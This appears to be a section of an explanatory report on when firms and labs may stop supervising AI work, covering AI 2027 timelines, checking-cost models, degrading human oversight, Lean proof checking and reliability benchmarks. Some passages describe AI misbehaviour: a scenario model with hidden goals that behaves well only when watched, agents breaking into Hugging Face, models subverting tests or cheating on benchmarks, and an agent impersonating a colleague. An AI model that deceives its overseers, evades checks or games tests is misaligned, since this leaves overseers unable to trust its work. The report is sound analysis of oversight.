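The *AI 2027* team has since moved its dates both later and earlier. When the scenario came out, the median estimates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By the joint statement, they were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, but it could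 still want those engineers to check the AI's code. In the interview, Lifland put a roughly one-in-four chance on the Automated Coder arriving after the late 2030s or 2040, partly because spending on computing power can't keep growing at its current rate.

### Fixing the flaws in the laboratory

People disagree about dates largely because they disagree about how AI learns. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will develop strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models bigger. In their view, whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its environment as well as its design, and building one will require feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. They doubt that recursive self-improvement would remove this limit, because a system can't overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves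 recursive self-improvement.

How soon AI becomes reliable in a new workplace depends largely on how many failures it must learn from. A new employee at a travel agency learns the office's habits in a few weeks, without making thousands of wrong bookings. If AI could learn as efficiently, each firm could train it much as it trains staff, and the slow cycle of release and repair that Narayanan and Kapoor describe might take weeks. If AI needs thousands of local examples, that cycle will take years wherever mistakes are expensive. In the *AI 2027* scenario, automated researchers are rapidly narrowing the gap between human and AI learning efficiency by September 2027, so laboratory research would shorten the time AI needs to learn in each workplace.

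Efficient learning wouldn't help as much with rare faults. Someone still has to encounter or simulate a failure that happens once in 100,000 cases before anyone can fix it. Proving that a system is reliable is slow for a similar reason. In the first section's $40,000 job, an organisation needed about 19,000 error-free cases before it could safely stop checking. A laboratory could run that many in an afternoon, but it would need correct answers to grade them against, and for many jobs only people can supply those. People might therefore keep checking high-assurance work for some time after the AI had become reliable enough to work unchecked.

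### What follows from the definition

Both groups define strong AGI as reliable, so the prediction that people will stop checking for mistakes once it arrives partly repeats the definition. This also makes the prediction hard to refute, because a defender can reply that any system that still needs checking isn't strong AGI yet.

The definition doesn't settle whether supervision ends, since organisations check top humans too. Software companies review their best engineers' code, and airlines put two pilots in the cockpit. If an error would be serious enough, the work is worth checking whoever does it. But strong AGI could also do the checking, at least as well as a person and more cheaply. A human checker would then be worth paying only to catch errors that the AI checkers miss. They may miss some, because copies of one model share their faults.

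The remaining empirical claim is that making models more capable also makes them more reliable, fast enough that error rates fall below break-even in job after job. This can happen well before strong AGI, because a bookkeeping agent has to be reliable at bookkeeping but needn't match top humans at anything else. The claim would be doubtful if models kept becoming more capable while their error rates in ordinary use stayed too high for firms to stop checking their work. It would also be doubtful if error rates fell only where firms had spent years collecting examples of failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

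### Mistakes and bad aims

People also supervise AI in case it pursues something they don't want. An accountant who misplaces a decimal point and one who embezzles both leave false figures in the books. More skill would help the careless accountant make fewer errors, but it would make the embezzler harder to catch.

OpenBrain has the second problem with Agent-4, which by September 2027 is better at AI research than any human but has different goals from those the company tried to give it. OpenBrain mostly trained it to succeed at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training couldn't distinguish honest statements from ones that only looked honest, so perfect honesty didn't earn the highest scores. Agent-4 makes few mistakes, yet the company has more reason than ever to watch it. The exact goals in the story are guesswork, and Lifland recalled giving them a probability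 of perhaps 10% or 20%.

The break-even formula works poorly for this risk. A company can estimate how often a system makes mistakes by checking a sample of its work. But a system that behaves well only while it expects checks would produce a clean sample, and the estimate would be worthless once the checks stopped. The possible loss is also far larger than in ordinary work, and checks are likely to catch a smaller share of problems as the system gets better at hiding what it does. The results of OpenBrain's tests of Agent-3 are equally consistent with a model that has absorbed the company's rules and one that is waiting for a chance to break them.

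OpenAI's plans reflect the same concern. The company wants an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision", and it admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The break-in took skill, so making the agents more competent wouldn't alone have prevented it.

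In the joint statement, all six writers agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls such as audits and restricted permissions can manage the danger even if a system's aims are imperfect. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They are more optimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's future reliability, but more worried about what happens once people rely on it. They might eventually hand over important decisions, but only to systems rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately controlled.

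### Handing over trust and decisions

Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI system not to do them serious harm, though it could if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the system makes the choices in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. A programmer who lets an AI write code, and couldn't spot a security hole hidden in it, has handed over trust. If the programmer also accepts nearly every suggestion after a two-second glance, they have handed over decisions as well.

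A human approver can remain in place after supervision no longer has any effect. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his Grand Vizier. The king still has formal authority, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the Vizier. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee has authority over a superintelligent system and approves its treaty with China without objection. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the system patiently explained why the members were wrong, and they came to agree.

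Kokotajlo's team expects powerful organisations to trust AI too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late. These organisations might let AI run its own data centres and improve itself without the supervision that might have guarded against bad aims. They might also keep people approving steps long after those people have stopped catching mistakes and "mostly just get in the way".

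One commenter objected that the idea of handing over trust is too vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but nobody would normally say its shareholders had handed over trust. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms. Another commenter thought that fully handing over decisions would require AI to be wise and competent at open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check, and that this might be a bigger obstacle than power-seeking. Mistakes and bad aims are also hard to tell apart in such tasks, so people who receive a poor safety strategy from an AI may not know which of the two produced it.

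*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

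## The view that supervision will be dropped before AI is reliable

Kokotajlo's team expects powerful organisations to trust AI too early. Catalini and colleagues, who work at MIT, Washington University and UCLA, expect ordinary firms to do so too, because checking will cost a firm more than it expects to lose by not checking. They model this mathematically in a February 2026 working paper.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

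The model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The cost to automate is the price of having an AI agent do the task, and it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the price of having a person confirm the result:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known, and *S* is the checker's experience. A compiler reveals some coding errors in milliseconds, while a start-up investment may take years to succeed or fail. A long wait makes verification expensive even if the review takes an hour, because the checker remains responsible for the outcome. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how the work will turn out, but experts also charge more. A checker with twice the experience of another and three times the wage costs 1.5 times as much per check.

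A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a worker. It pays for a check if verification costs less than the most it is willing to spend, which is roughly the *p* × *d* × *L* of the break-even formula. These two comparisons give four kinds of work:

| | People can check it affordably | People can't check it affordably |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents can do it cheaply** | Safe Industrial Zone (a short piece of code) | Runaway Risk Zone (an enormous AI-written program) |
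| **Agents can't do it cheaply** | Human Artisan Zone (fitting a kitchen) | Pure Tacit Zone (choosing which start-ups to fund) |

The Measurability Gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. As computing power grows, the first share approaches 100%, while the second depends on human time and experience. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the gap to widen. They also think chatbots and image generators spread first because users can check the results in seconds.

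The gap is only a rough measure of danger. Suppose agents can cheaply do 50% of tasks and people can affordably check 50%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, even though agents can cheaply do 20% of tasks that people cannot affordably check.

### Why a firm skips the check

Suppose a person writes a report for $60 and an agent writes it for $1. Checking the agent's report costs $30 and finds every error. The agent gets 5% of reports wrong. Each wrong report does $2,000 of damage, and the firm bears $200 of it.

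With a check, a report costs the firm $31. Without one, it costs $1 plus an expected loss of $10, so the firm skips the check and saves $20. But each unchecked report also costs other people $90 on average, which brings its total cost to $101, more than that of the human one.

Catalini and colleagues use the term "Trojan Horse" externality for unchecked output that looks like finished work but fails to do what people wanted, with much of the harm coming later and affecting others. Their examples include code that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness, and a tutoring program that pleases students by giving them the answers. If people can't check 40% of what agents produce, and a tenth of that unchecked work fails in this way, then 4% of the agents' output is waste that looks like production. In the paper's worst case, the Hollow Economy, official output soars while people get less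 and less of what they need.

Competition makes careful firms worse off. Buyers who can't tell checked reports from unchecked ones won't pay extra for checking. A firm that discovers a new kind of error also helps its rivals avoid it, so each firm has a reason to let others look for errors.

If the firm in the example were liable for the full $2,000, an unchecked report would cost it $101, so it would choose the checked one at $31. The paper therefore recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, in the hope that they would lead to an Augmented Economy, where checking keeps pace with what agents do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises the paper as a forecast that machines will do most work and people will move to verification. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to do that kind of work, but they disagree with the paper about whether firms will pay for it voluntarily.

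There is some evidence that firms don't always check AI's work before using it. MIT Sloan's account of the paper describes AI systems producing more code than anyone can audit and adds, "Often, the code ships anyway." The paper cites Google's DORA reports on software development, which link greater AI adoption to less stable software delivery. Neither source shows that the firms misjudged their own interests, because the extra code may be worth more to them than the failures cost.

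### The same AI with and without a supervisor

Suppose two firms use the same agent for the same reports, and it is wrong 5% of the time at both. Each error does $2,000 of damage. The first firm bears only $200 of that, so it employs no checkers, while the second bears all of it and checks every report. An outsider who judged the AI by the number of supervisors would wrongly conclude that the first firm had the better system.

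On this view, the removal of supervision reflects the cost of checking and who pays for errors, so it isn't evidence of capability, still less of transformative AI. In the model, firms also spend less on checking agents that behave better, so progress can reduce supervision too. A researcher would need to know that liability and the cost of checking had stayed the same before attributing a drop in supervision to progress.

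Cheaper AI doesn't make an existing check less worthwhile. If the agent in the example charged $20 instead of $1, skipping the check would still save $20. A lower price does, however, lead firms to automate more work. If the agent charged $55, each report would cost the firm $65 even without a check, so the firm would keep its human writer. Cheaper AI alone can therefore increase the amount of unchecked work. But for firms to drop checks they already pay for, something else must change, such as the price or quality of checking.

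### A shrinking supply of checkers

People learn to check work largely by doing it. An accountant who has reconciled hundreds of accounts recognises a suspicious one. If agents do the junior work, a firm saves money now but trains fewer of the experts it will need later, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the Missing Junior Loop. In the simplest version of their model, the stock of experience eventually settles at

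*S* = (practical work + simulated practice) / *r*

where *r* is the rate at which experience is lost. If practical work halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too. At unchanged wages, a $30 check then costs $60.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work. This supports the claim that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but the study didn't measure how well people check AI's work. The decline in expertise would also be slow. If experience is lost at 10% a year, half of the eventual fall would take about seven years. If AI becomes reliable as soon as Kokotajlo expects, the shortage of experts may come too late to matter much.

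Simulated practice could replace some of the lost work, as flight simulators do for pilots. But this has a limit, according to the paper, because developers who can simulate a task perfectly can also automate it.

Experts also help make themselves unnecessary. A lawyer who spends a year correcting an agent's contracts leaves a record that developers can use to train the next agent. Refusing the work achieves little, because another lawyer will accept it. The paper calls this the Codifier's Curse and counts it among the forces that undermine supervision. But the same process could make AI more reliable, and Lifland could accept the whole argument. The process is dangerous mainly if agents learn the experts' routine work without learning to handle unusual cases, while the experts' pay and numbers fall.

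### Supervisors who lose the ability to supervise

People who supervise AI may get worse at it while they are still doing the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to get their own task done and supervise the agent at the same time. Plans, explanations and actions appear faster than anyone can review them, so the user starts approving requests without much thought. They lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes it hard to take over when something goes wrong. They also get less practice at the work itself and may lose skill, an effect researchers have begun to measure. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

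Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they will train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop. The loop would be particularly misleading for a company deciding whether it still needs supervisors, because approval rates could rise while error rates stayed the same.

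They recommend changing both the software and the job. For example, checkers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and employers could plant known errors, rotate staff before they tire, and keep people who benefit from an approval from giving it. These measures cost money, on top of any extra pay needed to keep checkers attentive as errors become rarer, but they may still be worthwhile. Suppose that in the first section's $400 job, the measures raise the cost of a check from $5 to $8 and the catch rate from 40% to 80%. The break-even error rate falls from 3.1% to 2.5%, so a system that errs 3% of the time would be worth checking with these measures but not without them.

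Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent carries out a long series of actions that a person has to follow and authorise, whereas a search engine returns documents for a person to judge. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike the designs that keep them alert.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* explains how a careful organisation could also end up with weak human checkers. In its model, an organisation uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much practice and training to give them. Human skill and the checker both provide evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. If the checker is very good, extra human skill finds few additional errors, so the organisation pays for less of it. The cost becomes apparent when the checker fails:

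| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in these calculations bears all the harm from its errors. Over a long run of working and failed periods, it misses fewer errors with the strong checker (8.8%) than with the weak one (15.0%). It is weak mainly in the first periods after the checker fails. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps even less reviewing skill. With the medium checker, its reviewers find 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% when the organisation bears all the harm.

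Retraining people after the failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs. These numbers illustrate the model and weren't measured in real organisations. The result also assumes that the checker substitutes for human skill. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and improving them could lead an organisation to keep more of that judgement.

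### When a machine can check the work

A shortage of human checkers matters much less if machines can do the checking. The clearest example is in mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every year people claim to have proved it, and they are almost always wrong. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take a person 16 years.

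The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day and expressed "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions that had to be checked: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's core. The first question still needs human judgement, but people have to answer it only once, however long the proof is. That matters when AI produces results in bulk. OpenAI had released 377 in October, most of them from a single prompt.

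Lean makes checking a finished proof much less work and should catch nearly every logical error, so mathematicians can accept a proof from an unreliable AI. If Claude had produced a thousand faulty proofs first, Lean could have rejected them all. People can stop reading every line without harming correctness, although the check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Catalini and colleagues allow for such cases. They call work "easy" to verify when checking it takes much less work than understanding how the AI produced it, and they give mathematical proofs as an example.

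Most work has no equivalent of Lean, which can check a proof using only the proof and the statement it is meant to prove. No program can establish from a hospital discharge note alone whether the note is correct, because that depends on what happened to the patient. Someone also has to define precisely what counts as correct. Lean's library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but accountants have no comparable definition of a fair valuation.

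Software falls in between. Programs can test code automatically, but they only test what somebody specified. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which AI models learned during training to subvert the tests instead of fixing the code.

### AI reviewers and shared errors

Where there is no formal checker, a firm can have a second AI review the first one's work, which is cheap and can be very useful. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. But a person had written that draft, so there was no particular reason to expect the models to miss the same errors its author had missed, as they might when reviewing a similar model's work.

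Suppose an agent errs 5% of the time in the $400 job, and an AI reviewer finds 90% of the errors that the firm plants to test it. The firm expects only 0.5% of the work to go out wrong, well below the 1.56% break-even rate, so it dismisses its human checker. But suppose half of the agent's real errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer misses all of those but catches 90% of the rest. Then 2.75% of the work goes out wrong, and the human check would still have been worth its $5 cost. The AI reviewer is useful in both cases, but the firm was wrong to assume that it would find real errors as easily as planted ones.

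Catalini and colleagues model shared errors with a "correlation penalty", a number that multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from what people want. They assume it is much larger than one. Its real size probably varies with the work and with how different the checking model is from the model it checks. They recommend using independent models as checkers.

Human reviewers can share an AI's errors too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives the example of a reviewer and a second model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. A person who checks invoices against the same outdated price list as the AI will approve the same wrong prices. For such errors, a second source of information is more useful than a second reviewer, whether human or AI.

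### A model without measurements

Catalini and colleagues haven't calibrated their model to data. They assume the wage, the checking budget and the correlation penalty, and only sketch the part that explains why firms skip checks, leaving the full treatment for a later version. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations. The paper's proofs show what follows from its assumptions, but the size and timing of the danger depend on numbers that Catalini and colleagues don't estimate.

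The gap between the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to check may not widen. If the first share rises from 60% to 90% and better tools raise the second from 50% to 80%, the gap stays at 10 percentage points.

The assumption about drift matters even more. In the model, the degree to which agents do what people want settles at

*T* / (*T* + *η* × *G*)

where *T* is the share of human time spent steering and checking agents, *G* is the Measurability Gap when it is positive, and *η* is how strongly agents drift when people can't check them. Suppose people spend 10% of their time on this work and the gap is 40 percentage points. If *η* is 1, alignment settles at 20%. If *η* is 0.1, it settles at 71%, with the same gap and the same amount of supervision. Forecasters who expect AI to become reliable are in effect predicting that better training will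 push *η* towards zero. Firms could then stop checking for the selfish reasons that Catalini and colleagues describe and do little harm.

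## Is reliability rising as fast as capability?

Firms could stop checking AI's work without much harm if its errors became rare, mild or easy to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers whose four-part definition of reliability appears in the first section, tested whether this is happening. They compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models were much more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more reliable.

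### The Princeton tests

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds, cancel flights or change bookings. The Princeton group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

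Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An AI judge looked for rule violations, such as an excessive refund.

They turned the results into twelve scores between 0 and 1. Outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

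(2*s* − 1)²

where *s* is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because an operator can plan around a task that always fails. Three successes out of five score 0.04. Of the first section's two agents with a 60% success rate, the one that always succeeds on the same tasks would score 1. The one with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 over very many runs, though over only five it would average about 0.23, since small samples sometimes come out unanimous by luck.

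A robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy. If rewording the instructions cut an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, its prompt robustness would be 0.75.

Predictability covers calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which results to check. The overall predictability score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

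The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.975. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three parts.

The separate measures moved in different directions:

| Measure | Change across model generations |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low in all models, with little improvement |
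| Coping with tool faults and new data formats | Already close to the maximum in most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Varies widely, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Broken rules on τ-bench | Far fewer, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that consistent behaviour is easier in customer service, where the set of actions is limited, than in open-ended web research. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

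*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75% for 14 models. The group has since corrected the formula, so those figures may have changed. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

The need for supervision depends on accuracy as well as these scores. The break-even rule depends on the error rate, so a more accurate model needs less checking even if its remaining errors are as erratic as before. Discrimination determines whether a firm can check selectively. In Ahuja's finance tests, reviewers could skip about half of the output because the tool's stated confidence was informative. If a tool's confidence doesn't separate its good answers from its bad ones, the firm has to check everything until the error rate falls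 below break-even, and can then stop checking altogether.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but they think current models are too far from perfection for this to matter. In the essay, they estimate that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, the pattern of errors would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They don't think language-model agents are on course to reach that level.

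### How errors compound over a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 70 steps without an error, if the steps are independent (0.99⁷⁰ = 0.495). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 93%. If the first section's $400 job takes 70 steps and any error spoils the result, the agent would have to err less than once in about 4,400 steps to keep the job's error rate below the break-even rate of 1.56%.

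This calculation is too pessimistic if errors cluster, because the same number of errors then causes fewer runs to fail. It is also too pessimistic if agents repair their mistakes. Lifland's forecast relies on agents learning to do this, and failed runs suggest they have plenty of room to improve.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They had Claude read each run in full and trace the failure back to its first error. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged some problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

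One of the paper's examples shows how an early mistake can ruin the rest of a task. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents repair their errors and go on to succeed. Restarting the agent from just before its first error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats the ability to recover as a separate part of reliability, alongside the four that the Princeton group measured.

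### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates success on long tasks directly. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

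A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

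*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the model, the length of the task and luck. This is better news for operators than the Princeton results on consistency. The difference may come from the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and precisely specified, whereas an agent on GAIA has to navigate the open web.

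METR's tasks are also easier than most jobs because they are precisely specified. The people METR times have little background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

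Doublings of the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

### From 50% to 99%

The best public models can now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. On the update's new, harder tasks, which have checkable answers, this figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

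Few firms would leave an agent unsupervised with a 50% chance of failure. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out horizons at higher success rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, much as a radioactive substance decays. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

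0.5^(*t* / *h*)

and the horizon at success rate *q* is *h* × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5). For 80% this is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and for 99% it is about one seventieth.

Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably isn't constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. For every model it fell. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. In Hamilton's curve, the exponent in the formula becomes (*t* / *h*)^*k*, with *k* at about 0.6 for most AI models. Applied to a 27-hour horizon, the two versions give very different results at high success rates:

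| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

METR's measured 80% horizons don't follow either curve closely. The first curve puts them at 0.32 of the 50% horizon and the second at 0.15. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 0.07, although METR corrected a mistake in its measurements the following month. With ratios this varied, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours might have an 80% horizon of two to seven hours.

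Nobody has a good measurement of time horizons at 99% reliability. METR explains that it would need many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The estimate also depends heavily on the type of curve fitted to the data. Ord notes that METR's type fits slightly better than Hamilton's, yet gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires such reliability.

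The long-run rate of improvement is less uncertain, at least for reliability levels up to 80%. In METR's original data, which end in March 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar. By this measure, reliability is rising as fast as capability, but from a much lower starting point. The low ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 casts some doubt on this, but it comes from a single model. If the 99% horizon follows the same trend at the current pace, it will reach 27 hours after the 50% horizon did, with a lag of about 22 months under the constant-rate model and about three years under the other model.

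The measured pace of progress depends on which tasks are tested. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that the strongest models of 2026 began to exceed the range of the tests or to cheat on them. An agent that exploits a flaw in the scoring may look reliable in a test but fail to do the work a customer wants.

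### Success in realistic work

Most paid work has no automatic scoring. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. In the first round, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the new model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

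The number of successes rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while failures fell by two fifths, from 97.5% of projects to 58.7%. Both figures measure the same progress. The rise in successes will matter more to a company deciding which projects to try with AI, and the fall in failures will matter more to a client deciding whether to inspect the result. The client should still inspect every project, unless inspection costs more than a poor result would.

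*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete tasks from its own researchers' work without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success depended heavily on the type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

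The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices could bias the trend in either direction. The figures understate the progress if the researchers gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would avoid both problems.

The research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

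In Epoch's tests, the models showed weaknesses that would be a problem in an unsupervised worker. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about having a model review itself. But Epoch judged the models by its own employees' standard, and many firms would accept less. The tasks also came from a single research organisation.

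METR's less clear-cut tasks gave similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, one of the Princeton group, said he wasn't surprised. But METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

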